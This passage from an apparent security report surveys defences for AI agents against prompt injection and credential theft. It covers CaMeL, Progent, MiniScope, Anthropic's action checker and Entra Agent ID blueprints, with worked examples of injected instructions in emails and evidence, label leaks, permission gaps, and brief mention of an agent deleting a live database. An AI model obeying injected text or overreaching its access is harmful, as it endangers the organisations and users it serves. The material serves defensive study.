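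Anthropic's automatic check is a second model that allows or blocks each risky action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Text injected into those pages or files therefore cannot directly influence its decisions. The check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions agents had attempted in real work, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

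### CaMeL

A checker of this kind must judge whether the user wanted an action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies less on such judgements because the model that plans the actions never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL and explains its parts. Suppose the clerk asks her agent to send the March invoice to the address in Bob's latest email.

1. A planner model sees the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts an address, finds the invoice and sends it.
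2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the email to a reader model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records its source. It labels the invoice too, and the labels follow the data through the program.
4. Before it sends the invoice, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an invoice to go only to the customer named on it.

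If Bob's email contains a hidden request for the payroll, the planner never receives it. The reader does, but it can only return a value, and the program has no step that opens the payroll. The hidden text could still make the reader return an attacker's address, but the policy would then stop the invoice from going there.

The main test of such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and hides malicious instructions in what their tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that CaMeL affects how well agents do their tasks and requires developers to change the agent's internal design.

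The drawback is clearest when the request does not contain the plan. If the clerk says "do what Alice's email asks", the steps are in the email, which the planner is not allowed to read. If the planner could take its steps from the email, anyone who can write to the clerk could direct the agent. Someone also has to write the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data can go.

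The labels can also miss information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes two leaks that Garby and colleagues found. In the first, a program sets a message's priority to "normal", then changes it to "high" if Bob's email contains a complaint. If there is no complaint, the program skips the change, and "normal" keeps its trusted label even though it now reveals that Bob didn't complain. The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure, and the pattern of failures can reveal information that the policy was supposed to protect.

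Several successors address these limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formally verified interpreter and tests an agent built on it, using AgentDojo's banking tasks and some of CaMeL's policies. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, so that a system can check a plan before running it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to several agents and proves that they keep to their plans. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of a plan they follow. For example, if the plan is to refund a customer once they have returned a lamp, a false tracking record can trigger the refund without adding a step to the plan.

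### Progent and MiniScope

Progent lets the agent read untrusted text but limits its tool calls. A language model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their arguments, such as allowing a refund only for order 1182 and only up to $80. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any that the rules do not allow. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that works out what a set of rules implies, then compares them with the old ones. The new rules take effect immediately if they allow nothing that the old rules blocked, and otherwise they need approval.

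This design can handle the request to follow the instructions in Alice's email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. If the instructions are to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, the model proposes adding the tools to read mail and post to Slack, and the user approves. If one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent needs another expansion of its permissions, which the user can refuse.

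On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about the same share of tasks. The researchers had the system approve every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically, so the 1.0% does not depend on careful users. Rules written from the request alone and never updated gave 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from the first set of rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the risk of approval fatigue is lower than with a prompt for every action. But Anthropic's testers suggest that many users would not review even these expansions as carefully as that person did.

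*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional program, rather than a language model, to choose an agent's permissions. The program arranges an application's OAuth scopes from narrow to broad, then finds the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. The user approves any new permission, much as a phone user allows an app to use the camera. On the same task, commercial language models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the agent's running time.

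*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may be more than one smallest set of permissions. One scope might let an agent read every message in one folder, and another only the subject lines in all folders. Neither contains the other, so someone has to judge which is riskier. MiniScope makes such choices with a cost formula. It does not block extra calls within an approved scope, so an agent given permission to issue refunds in order to refund order 1182 could also refund order 1183.

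### Comparing the results

| System | Test | Tasks completed | Attacks stopped | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Comparable to an undefended agent | Nearly all | Someone must write the policies |
| Progent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | About the same as without it | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | 6% of rule updates need approval |
| MiniScope | Artificial requests in ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured | Confirmation rate of 18% to 60% in simulated Gmail use |
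| Task-based scoping | 100 legitimate office tasks | 77% kept every permission they needed | No attacks run | The other 23% fail or need more access |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Commands shown to 1,053 testers | Not measured | 89% of dangerous commands | Prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

Only the rows for CaMeL and Progent come from the same benchmark, and even these are not fully comparable. Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent without two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different hotel, because they reasoned that an attacker who controls the hotel information could do this without prompt injection. The underlying model also makes a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

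Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 720 injection attempts against newer Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without auto mode's check, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapts to the newer ones may do better.

An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed even when only 1% of attempts work, and AgentDojo counts successful attacks without weighing the damage they do. In the refund example, a 1% chance of misleading an agent that can refund every order puts an average of $8,000 at risk per attempt. If the agent can refund only order 1182, the average is 80 cents.

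## Agent identities and credential brokers

A firm that tailors permissions to each task has to issue them many times a day. If the clerk's firm avoided this work by giving all 200 of its agents one shared account with a long-lived password, a thief who copied the password from any agent would have the access of all 200, and the logs would not show which agent had done what. Newer systems give each agent its own identity and issue tokens when the agent needs them. Some also put a gateway between agents and outside services, so that the agents never hold the keys to those services.

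These measures reduce what an intruder gains from one agent. But a service that issues every token or holds every key can act for all the agents, so it is itself a command network.

### Blueprints and agent identities

Microsoft's system is Entra Agent ID, an extension of the identity service behind Microsoft 365. A firm creates a blueprint, a shared template for agents of one kind, and then makes agent identities from it. The clerk's firm could create an "invoice agent" blueprint and make 40 agent identities, one for each clerk, and give those identities different permissions.

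According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no credentials of its own because the blueprint holds them. Microsoft states in one sentence of its page on blueprints that each agent has its own credentials, but the rest of the page places them on the blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that testers tried to add a credential directly to an agent identity and could not.

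An agent working on its own gets a token in two exchanges, which Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes:

1. The software running the agent sends Entra the blueprint's credential and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns a token that is good only for the next exchange.
2. The software presents that token and names a service, such as Microsoft's interface to mail and files. Entra returns an access token with that agent's permissions.

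The software must therefore be able to use the blueprint's credential. If the credential is a secret stored on the same machine, and the agent can run commands there, a prompt injection could make the agent send the secret to an attacker, who could then act as all 40 invoice agents. For production systems, Microsoft prefers managed identities, which let a program on its cloud authenticate without a stored secret.

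### The person behind the request

When a clerk is signed in and asks her agent for something, the token can name her as the user and the agent as the actor. The agent then cannot open anything she could not open herself. This prevents the confused deputy problem in Goel's example of a shared assistant.

An agent that runs overnight has no user, so its token names only the agent. Microsoft's *Plan your agent identity architecture* describes such agents' access as broad and tenant-wide. Each agent's link to a person is its sponsor, who is accountable for it. In Compass Security's tests, sponsors could not change the agent's permissions or credentials, so a firm also needs someone on call who can disable it.

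The record identifies whose authority the agent used but not where its instructions came from. If hidden text in a supplier's invoice makes the clerk's agent forward the payroll, the token still identifies the clerk and her agent, and an investigator has to find the invoice some other way. Microsoft's activity logs list an agent's requests as those of an ordinary application, so the investigator also has to match them with the sign-in logs to identify the agent.

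### One credential for many customers

A supplier can publish a blueprint for other organisations to add to their tenants. Each agent identity made from the blueprint works only in the customer's tenant, but the supplier keeps the blueprint's credential. Whoever holds that credential can act as any of the blueprint's agents in any tenant that has added the blueprint, much as the ConnectWise credential gave access to ConnectWise customers' tenants.

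The new design can put more accounts behind one credential than the old one. An ordinary application has one identity in each tenant, but Datadog Security Labs found that a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each, so a supplier with 100 customers could have 25,000. Compass Security found that a blueprint can always create new agents in a customer's tenant, and that these can inherit permissions the customer has already approved. To shut out someone who has stolen the credential, the customer therefore has to disable or remove the blueprint in its tenant, not just delete the existing agents.

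Both companies demonstrated cross-tenant attacks in their own tests, and Datadog Security Labs published its demonstration in June 2026. Datadog sells security monitoring, so it benefits from concern about such attacks. But the risk comes from where the credential is stored, and Microsoft itself warns that a compromised blueprint can affect every agent under it.

The supplier, the customer and Microsoft each control a different part of the defence. The supplier has to protect the credential. Datadog Security Labs points out that a customer cannot prevent a theft from the supplier by restricting its own administrators. The customer can refuse permissions the agent does not need, monitor the agent and remove the blueprint. Microsoft, which runs the platform, decides which permissions customers cannot grant to an agent.

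### One blueprint for each trust boundary

Microsoft recommends one blueprint for each trust boundary, an area in which a firm assumes that one compromise affects everything. Agents that share a machine, secrets, files and a network belong within the same boundary. Microsoft's *Agent ID design patterns* leaves the firm to decide where its boundaries are.

If the clerk's firm divides its 200 agents equally among five blueprints, each with a separate credential, a thief who steals one credential gets 40 agents, but one who takes over an administrator account with the right role gets all 200. Compass Security found that the Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles could each add a new credential to a blueprint, as could the blueprint's owner. The firm should therefore give the five blueprints different owners and activate the two roles only when someone needs them.

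Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reported that, for a time, one of those roles let its holder take over any application's identity in the tenant, including applications unrelated to agents. Silverfort sells identity security, but Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* (2026) reports that Microsoft accepted the finding and fixed the flaw.

Microsoft's test for a trust boundary covers machines and secrets but not the text that agents read. Two agents with separate blueprints can still be compromised by the same email, or one can pass an injection to the other through a shared folder. Microsoft also sees no security benefit in separate identities for agents' memory, because a shared store usually filters data by session. That is reasonable if the filter works, but if agents can read notes from one another's sessions, the store adds an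 influence arrow between every pair of them.

### Permissions outside the restrictions

Microsoft stops anyone from giving agents certain powerful roles and permissions, including the permission that the ConnectWise attackers probably used to add credentials. Microsoft's page on authorisation says agents cannot have "tenant-wide write or control", but tests and other parts of the documentation contradict this.

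Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Microsoft's system blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of those 944 may be harmless, but the testers rated six as dangerous. Two of the six allow much the same harm as blocked permissions.

| Blocked for agents | Allowed for agents | What the allowed one permits |
|---|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Application.ReadUpdate.All | Adding a credential to another application |
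| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Making an account a Global Administrator |
| Global Administrator role | Exchange Administrator role | Managing the firm's mail system |

The testers used the second of these permissions to make an account in their own tenant a Global Administrator. They also found no limits on the roles an agent could hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, where an Owner has full control of its assigned resources.

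An administrator still has to grant any of these permissions, but may rely on Microsoft to have blocked everything serious. Microsoft's published list of blocked permissions also has no entry for reading or sending mail, though it does include permissions to read every file or chat in a tenant.

Microsoft also allows agents to hold the AI Administrator role. If the role works for an agent as it did in Compass Security's tests, a prompt injection could lead one agent to add a credential to a blueprint, which would give access to every agent made from that blueprint. A firm can avoid this by never giving an agent that role. The tests took about two weeks, and Microsoft is still changing the system, so the firm should test the assignments in its own tenant instead of relying on a list from 2026.

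### What a broker has to be worth

A credential broker can issue an agent a short-lived token, as Entra does, or act as a gateway that makes calls for the agent without giving it the key. A gateway can also cap spending and check the arguments of each call.

Suppose each of the firm's 200 agents stores lasting keys to a different set of systems worth $100,000, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $200,000 a year. The firm then moves the keys to a broker, which gives each agent access only to what its current task needs, worth $5,000. The expected loss through the agents falls to $10,000 a year, but the broker now holds the keys to all $20 million worth of systems.

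| Yearly chance that an attacker takes over the broker | Expected loss through agents | Expected loss through the broker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broker | $200,000 | None | $200,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

If the broker is as easy to take over as an agent, the firm is slightly worse off on average and could lose everything at once. The firm breaks even when the broker's yearly risk of being taken over is 0.95%. It has good reason to expect a lower risk, because its security team can protect one server better than 200 agents, and a broker can run fixed code that does not follow instructions in emails, unless the firm uses a language model to decide who gets a key.

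The firm could run five brokers, each holding the keys for 40 agents, so that a break-in at one exposes $4 million. But if all five run the same software, an attacker can use one flaw to break into all of them.

### The LiteLLM incidents

LiteLLM is open-source software for connecting programs to language models from different companies. A firm can run it as a gateway that stores the firm's keys for those companies and gives each program a virtual key, which works only at the gateway. Attackers exploited LiteLLM in two ways in spring 2026.

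On 24 March, attackers published two altered versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Malware in these versions searched each machine that installed them for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent what it found to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. The attackers apparently used Trivy to obtain a credential for publishing the package.

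LiteLLM's official gateway image and its hosted service were safe because they used pinned versions of the software. The attack reached machines that had installed the package directly, including many that build software automatically. Some of their owners may not have known they were using LiteLLM. Willison (2026) relays a count of 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the altered versions.

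LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more reliable, since it runs the package repository and removed the files. Willison's source counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, which may cover only part of the period. Neither download count measures the number of victims, because a build machine may download the same package many times a day.

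In August, two security companies analysed files that the attackers had collected. CloudSEK linked the files to more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), which warns that this is not a count of victims. Hudson Rock found 118,829 copies of data from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. That article also gives an estimate of 434,000 exposed build pipelines, but this number probably counts files, because it almost exactly matches the 433,909 files in Hudson Rock's archive.

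According to TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found they still worked, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

The second attack targeted gateways directly. LiteLLM's gateway checked each caller's key against its database, and a flaw let a caller without a valid key insert database commands into that check. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the public record of the flaw, says that an attacker could read the database and perhaps change it, and so gain access to the credentials the gateway managed. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports attempts, within about 36 hours of disclosure, to read the tables that held virtual keys and the keys for model companies. By 8 May, CISA had listed the flaw as under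 active attack. A firm with an exposed gateway would have had to replace all of those keys, even though an attempt to read the tables doesn't prove that the attacker got them.

The two attacks call for opposite responses to new versions. PyPI recommends waiting a few days, such as three, before installing a release. That would have kept out the March malware, but SolarWinds' customers would have had to wait almost nine months to avoid theirs. A firm that also waited three days to install security fixes could have left its gateway open while attackers were already trying to exploit the second flaw. PyPI therefore advises firms to let security fixes through early, which requires a person or tool to tell a genuine fix from an altered release.

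Limits on connections avoid that choice. Only the firm's own agents need to reach the gateway, and a firewall that blocked everyone else would have kept strangers away from the flawed key check. A gateway for language models also needs to contact only a short list of companies, and a firewall that blocked all other outgoing connections would have stopped an infected gateway from sending its keys to an unknown address.

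### Short-lived tokens

The access tokens in Compass Security's demonstrations lasted about 10 or 20 minutes, so a thief would have to use a copied token quickly, and one found in an old log would be useless. PyPI gives the same reason for replacing long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. LiteLLM and another package hit in the same campaign have since made that change.

A short token lifetime protects much less against a hijacked agent than against a stolen token. When a ten-minute token expires, the agent can request another, and the request is genuine because it comes from the agent itself. Ten minutes is also long enough for an agent to do a great deal of damage.

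In the broker calculation, each agent exposed only $5,000 because the broker limited it to its current task. If the broker grants any token that the agent's role allows, a hijacked agent can reach all $100,000 in a few requests. The expected loss through agents then returns to $200,000, and the broker adds its own risk. The broker therefore has to check each request against a task record that the agent cannot change, such as an order number an employee picked from a form, and refuse requests once the task is finished.

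Microsoft also lets firms set a policy that blocks agents it rates as risky, though a hijacked agent that reads mail at its usual pace may not look unusual. It lets a coordinator create an agent identity for a single session and delete it afterwards, which leaves no idle account to steal. But this adds a delay, and an intruder who controls the coordinator can create another identity.

The credential used to obtain tokens may last much longer than the tokens themselves. Microsoft advises firms to replace blueprint certificates at least once a year. Someone who steals a certificate and its key soon after a replacement could obtain fresh ten-minute tokens for most of a year. Disabling the blueprint stops this for all its agents at once, although tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

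### Harmless permissions that combine

A broker that checks agents one at a time can approve permissions that are dangerous in combination. Parisel's graph of which agents can influence which others is meant to find such combinations. He proposes adding a principle of "least autonomy" to least privilege. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents, and a firm should limit how widely those actions span the organisation.

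The firm should also list which agents may influence which, and look for three kinds of dangerous combination:

- An agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- A path of influence joins two areas that the firm wants to keep apart, such as finance and production systems.

Parisel's invented company contains an example of the second kind. One agent files evidence for review and waits for a release, and another reads the evidence and decides whether to grant it. Neither has an unreasonable permission, but the first can influence the decision on its own request. When the reviewer is an agent, a sentence planted in the evidence might be enough to change its decision.

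The method can miss the same loop when both agents work in one department. In Parisel's example, the graph has an arrow only where the score is about 0.22 or more, the score for a pair of sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering. If both agents worked only in Finance, no pair of their resources could score above 0.0625, so the graph would have no arrow between them. Parisel leaves such local links to ordinary controls. But an agent that requests payments and one that approves them may well both work in Finance, so a firm should check for approval loops within departments as well as between them.

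With 200 agents and 50 permitted actions each, a program compares at most about 100 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can do. Getting a correct list of actions is harder. In Entra, the permissions an agent inherits from its blueprint do not appear on the agent's own record, so a list compiled from those records would omit them.

If all the agents in Parisel's graph exchange messages with one coordinator and the scores are high enough, each agent can reach every other through the coordinator and has the effective autonomy of all 200. A broker that returns only tokens does not create these links because it carries no text between agents, but a gateway that also stores shared notes or conversation history does.

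## Which ways of dividing authority carry over to AI agents

In each of the six attacks from SolarWinds to Binance, the intruders got most of their reach from one central point.

| Case | Central point | What multiplied the damage | What held | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The system that built Orion updates | Signed updates for up to 18,000 customers, and Orion's powerful accounts | Firewalls that blocked Orion's outgoing connections | Servers and passwords, yes; stolen email, no |
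| KA-SAT, 2022 | The modem management system | One system commanded modems across much of Europe | Separate management of government and mobility customers | Yes, but it took months and nearly 30,000 new modems |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | A store of customers' tokens | Lasting tokens for perhaps 700 organisations, and keys left in support records | Central revocation, after 12 days | Access, yes; copied records, no |
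| Stryker, 2026 | A Global Administrator account | A wipe command with no effective cap | Medical products on separate networks and clouds | Devices, yes; some personal data, no |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | One application credential | The credential worked in every customer's tenant | Tenants that had never approved the application | Access, yes; any data read, no |
| Binance, 2026 | The wallet-signing service | The service signed what the attackers' script submitted | A freeze by the companies that issue two of the stolen currencies | About 45% frozen or intercepted within five days |

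In most of these cases, the safeguards that worked were ones the attackers' credentials did not control. DatacenterDynamics reports that the KA-SAT attack also spared users of Viasat's other networks around the world. The freeze after the Binance theft worked because the thieves similarly had no power over the issuers.

The table probably understates how often boundaries work, because an attack that stops at the first machine rarely makes the news. Cloud companies do publish accounts of failures that stayed small, so those accounts are better evidence about partitions.

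### Cell-based design in cloud services

A cell is a complete, independent copy of a service that handles a share of the customers. A thin routing layer sends each customer to the right cell. The Amazon Web Services guide *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments. If ten cells share 100 requests equally and one fails, the other 90 requests still go through.

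Neon's *Building an agentic data platform resilient to cloud failures* gives a recent example. Neon, a database host, had eight cells in one AWS region when part of that region had problems on 8 May 2026. Seven cells switched to healthy machines and one did not, so the incident affected about 13% of the region's databases. Neon says the cells cut the impact roughly tenfold, but that assumes a single large system would have failed completely, when it might have switched over correctly.

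*Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes Physalia, which AWS built to track where it stores copies of customers' data. In 2011, a faulty network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one zone (a group of data centres) unavailable. The volumes' attempts to recover then overloaded a shared control system and caused errors across the region. Physalia replaced the shared database with a very large number of cells, each running on seven machines and holding the records of one volume.

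By 2020, Physalia ran in more than 60 zones. Brooker and colleagues published data for one installation, where storage servers reached their records on the first try more often after the change (p = 0.00008). Some of the gain may have come from another part of the design, which keeps each cell's machines close to the customer's.

These accidents show that cells can contain faults and overload, but an attacker who steals an administrator's password for one cell will try it on the others. KA-SAT is better evidence that a partition can limit an attack. In that case, the two groups of customers had different operators.

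Cells are expensive to build and run. AWS lists extra infrastructure, a more complex design, specialised tools and the routing layer among the drawbacks. Slack took a year and a half to move its most critical services to cells. Brooker and colleagues also acknowledge that a single system is simpler and that, in their experience, simplicity makes a system more reliable.

A single shared component can cancel the benefit of dividing authority. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Three independent programs, in three zones, kept the service's internet address up to date, but all three worked from plans produced by one planner. AWS used one plan for the whole region because it made capacity easier to manage. One program ran late and replaced a new plan with an old one.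 Another then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the service with no address. New connections failed for nearly three hours.

### Seven designs and what they rely on

Partitions are one of seven ways to limit authority that appear in these cases and experiments. Each relies on an assumption that agents may not meet.

| Design | What it relies on | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|---|
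| Partitions | Compartments share nothing that lets a failure cross | In altered form: they must also separate text and memory |
| Second-person approval | An independent person reads each request | In altered form: only for rare, large actions |
| Quantity limits | A tool can count the harmful action | Whole |
| Short-lived credentials | The attacker cannot get a new one | Whole against theft, hardly at all against a hijacked agent |
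| Per-task scopes | A trusted source shows in advance what the task needs | In altered form: routine tasks first |
| Outbound connection limits | The program needs few destinations | Whole for closed jobs, hardly at all for agents that deal with strangers |
| Staged changes | The first users reveal the fault | In altered form: someone must check the agents' work |

### Partitions

If the clerk's firm split its 200 agents into five cells, each with its own broker, credentials and files, a thief with one cell's credentials would reach a fifth of the agents' systems. But an email with injected text could still go to all five cells.

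Cloud engineers face a similar problem with "poison pills", requests that pass a system's checks but crash the software that processes them. Brooker and colleagues observe that copies of a program in the same state tend to hit the same bug together. Physalia therefore divides its machines into groups called colours, which do not communicate with each other, and engineers update one colour at a time.

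Each cell of agents therefore needs its own notes, memory and message channels. Anything passed between cells should have a fixed form, such as an invoice number and an amount. The firm should also divide its agents by who can write to them, so that those reading strangers' mail do not share a cell with those paying suppliers. An email sent to every cell could still mislead many mail-reading agents, but it would not directly reach the agents that control the money.

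### Second-person approval

A second administrator at a company like Stryker might see a few wipe requests a week. If the clerk's firm has 200 agents that each do 50 tasks a day, and 10% of tasks need approval, people have to read 1,000 requests a day, which takes 33 hours at two minutes each. If only one task in 1,000 needs approval, the reviews take 20 minutes a day.

Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, which shows why the smaller number matters. The approver should also see the tool's own record of what it is about to do, because a misled agent may describe a harmful action as routine.

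Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. In an advisory review, a person can record a rejection, but the action can still go ahead. An effective gate connects the decision to whatever carries out the action, so a rejection stops it. A firm can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless request and checking whether the agent can still complete it.

### Quantity limits

Early in Physalia's use, a bug corrupted some cells so that they looked empty. The central control program was allowed to delete empty cells, and it deleted these. Brooker and colleagues then added a limit that keeps the program from working faster than the expected rate of change, and a "big red button" that lets staff pause it.

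Something similar happened during the 2025 outage, when health checks failed on working equipment and automatic systems took it out of service. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

Neither case involved an attacker, but in both, a program with valid authority acted on false information, much as a misled agent would. A limit on quantity would have reduced the damage without anyone having to detect the error. Quantity limits carry over best for this reason, because the tool counts wipes or refunds the same way whether a prompt injection, a bug or a thief caused them.

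Ordinary use can show where to set the limit. If the firm's support agents have never wiped more than two laptops in a day, a cap of three will rarely get in the way. But a cap on the number of actions does little when a single action can do the harm, such as the delegation at Binance or an email containing the whole payroll.

### Short-lived credentials

Short-lived tokens do little against a hijacked agent, and they make every agent depend on the service that issues them. During the October 2025 AWS outage, some machines in Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, could not renew their expired credentials. Automatic systems tried to replace those machines, but AWS was having trouble starting new ones. AWS finished restoring the affected Redshift systems more than 25 hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

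If a broker fails for two hours, agents with one-hour tokens will all stop, while agents with 24-hour tokens will mostly keep working. The firm could use one-hour tokens for payments and longer ones for jobs that only read harmless data, such as stock levels. It should also test what its agents do when they can't renew a token, because an agent that stops and waits is safer than one that looks for another credential.

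### Per-task scopes

Narrow scopes suit agents better than people in one respect. An administrator would not put up with requesting new permissions 50 times a day, but software can request them in a fraction of a second. It is still hard to know which permissions an open-ended task will need before it starts.

Even when each task is correctly scoped, an agent can gain too much access over many tasks. An agent allowed to read one customer's record per task can read 10,000 records over 10,000 tasks. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Starting each task with an empty memory would help, as would a daily cap on the total number of records that all agents can read.

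Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record on refunds is no evidence that the agent can safely delete accounts, so a firm should test each class separately.

### Outbound connection limits

A short list of approved destinations suits an agent that only pays suppliers, but not one that has to deal with strangers. The firm can sometimes divide the work between an agent that reads websites but has no access to private files and another that has the files but no outside connections. The first agent returns its findings in a fixed form, such as a price and a date. This works for looking up a price, but not for writing a personal reply to a customer's complaint.

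An attacker can also steal data through an approved destination. If the firewall allows a popular file-sharing service, an attacker with an account there can have the agent upload files to that account. The rule should allow only the firm's own account on the service, which requires a gateway that can read the request.

### Staged changes

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, used to send some configuration changes to its whole network at once. After two of these changes caused outages in late 2025, it built Snapstone, a system that releases a change gradually and reverses it automatically if monitoring shows a problem. In one service, changes go to customers on the free plan first. That service's release process started more than 50 times in one week of spring 2026, so staged updates can still be frequent.

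Cloudflare can tell within minutes that a website has stopped loading, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may report success, and error rates will look normal. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the agents' work against the task's requirements during the first stage of a new model or prompt's rollout.

Cloudflare also keeps the last working configuration and goes back to it when a new one is unreadable. A firm can do the same with prompts and plugins, and with a model if the supplier still offers the old version. But staged releases do not protect against prompt injection, because an attacker's email can change what an agent does without going through a release.

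### Where the analogy is weakest

An AI agent corresponds to the administrator at the console, and it may act on any text it reads. Its tools are much more like modems, which carry out a fixed set of commands. For example, nothing written in an email can raise a limit in the code of a refund tool.

Text can mislead administrators too, and the attackers at Binance deceived an engineer with a false job interview. But that took weeks and compromised one engineer, while a single email may mislead many copies of the same model within minutes. Lessons about limiting the commands a console can issue therefore carry over better than lessons about choosing and training its users.

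Agents also need more varied access than most consoles. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share take actions rather than only reading data. An agent limited to a few tools may be safe but not very useful.

An agent that needs 100 resources over a month may need only five in any one hour, which weakens this objection. The objection is strongest for jobs that require all the access at once, such as searching a company's files for a lawsuit. The firm can then make the access read-only and block outside connections until the search is over.

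Influence between agents is the most serious weakness of the analogy. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one showing who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another showing where information came from and where it can go. An inbox belongs on both, because an agent needs permission to open it and strangers can write to it.

A map of a command network may need to show only who has authority over whom. In the clerk's firm, a map like this would show no path from the clerk's agent to the payments agent, even though a shared folder connects them. The map shows only the minimum an agent can reach, so the firm also has to include every folder, memory store and message channel that could carry an instruction.

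### Measuring a stolen token in resource-hours

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 resources, such as mailboxes, databases and folders. A simple measure of a stolen token's blast radius is the number of resources it opens multiplied by the hours it stays valid. In the table, a thief copies the token as soon as the organisation's broker issues it, and nobody revokes it.

| Type of token | Resources | Lifetime | Resource-hours from one stolen token | Resource-hours from an agent hijacked for 90 days |
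|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1,000 | 90 days | 2,160,000 | 2,160,000 |
| Team | 100 | 24 hours | 2,400 | 216,000 |
| Task | 5 | 1 hour | 5 | 10,800 |

Replacing the shared token with a task token reduces the exposure from theft by a factor of 432,000. The narrower scope contributes a factor of 200 and the shorter lifetime a factor of 2,160.

The last column shows an agent that an attacker controls for 90 days and that renews its token whenever it expires. The token's shorter lifetime then makes no difference, and only the factor of 200 remains. That factor depends on the broker issuing each token for a genuine task. If the agent can get a token for any of its team's resources just by asking, the exposure rises from 10,800 to as much as 216,000 resource-hours.

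The measure also doesn't count how much the attacker can collect over time. If each task opens five resources, 20 tasks could open all 100 of the team's resources. An attacker who can copy each one in a few seconds could end up with everything, even though no token ever opened more than five.

The measure is even less useful for actions that nobody can undo. In the case Jarmak reports, an agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. At that speed, an agent with a task token could delete five databases in 45 seconds. Cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to ten minutes would lower the measure from 5 to about 0.8, but the agent could still delete all five. The organisation should therefore also count the resources that each token can delete, disclose or spend beyond recovery.

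An attacker who takes over the broker can issue tokens for all 1,000 resources, whichever type of token the organisation normally uses. If the security team takes a day to regain control, the exposure is 24,000 resource-hours. That is 4,800 times the exposure from one stolen task token, so as an organisation reduces the access each token grants, a larger share of its remaining risk lies in the broker.

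Ten brokers with 100 resources each would reduce the exposure from one takeover to 2,400 resource-hours. This works only if the brokers have separate administrators, separate signing keys, and no shared software flaws.

### Do agents only inherit old access problems?

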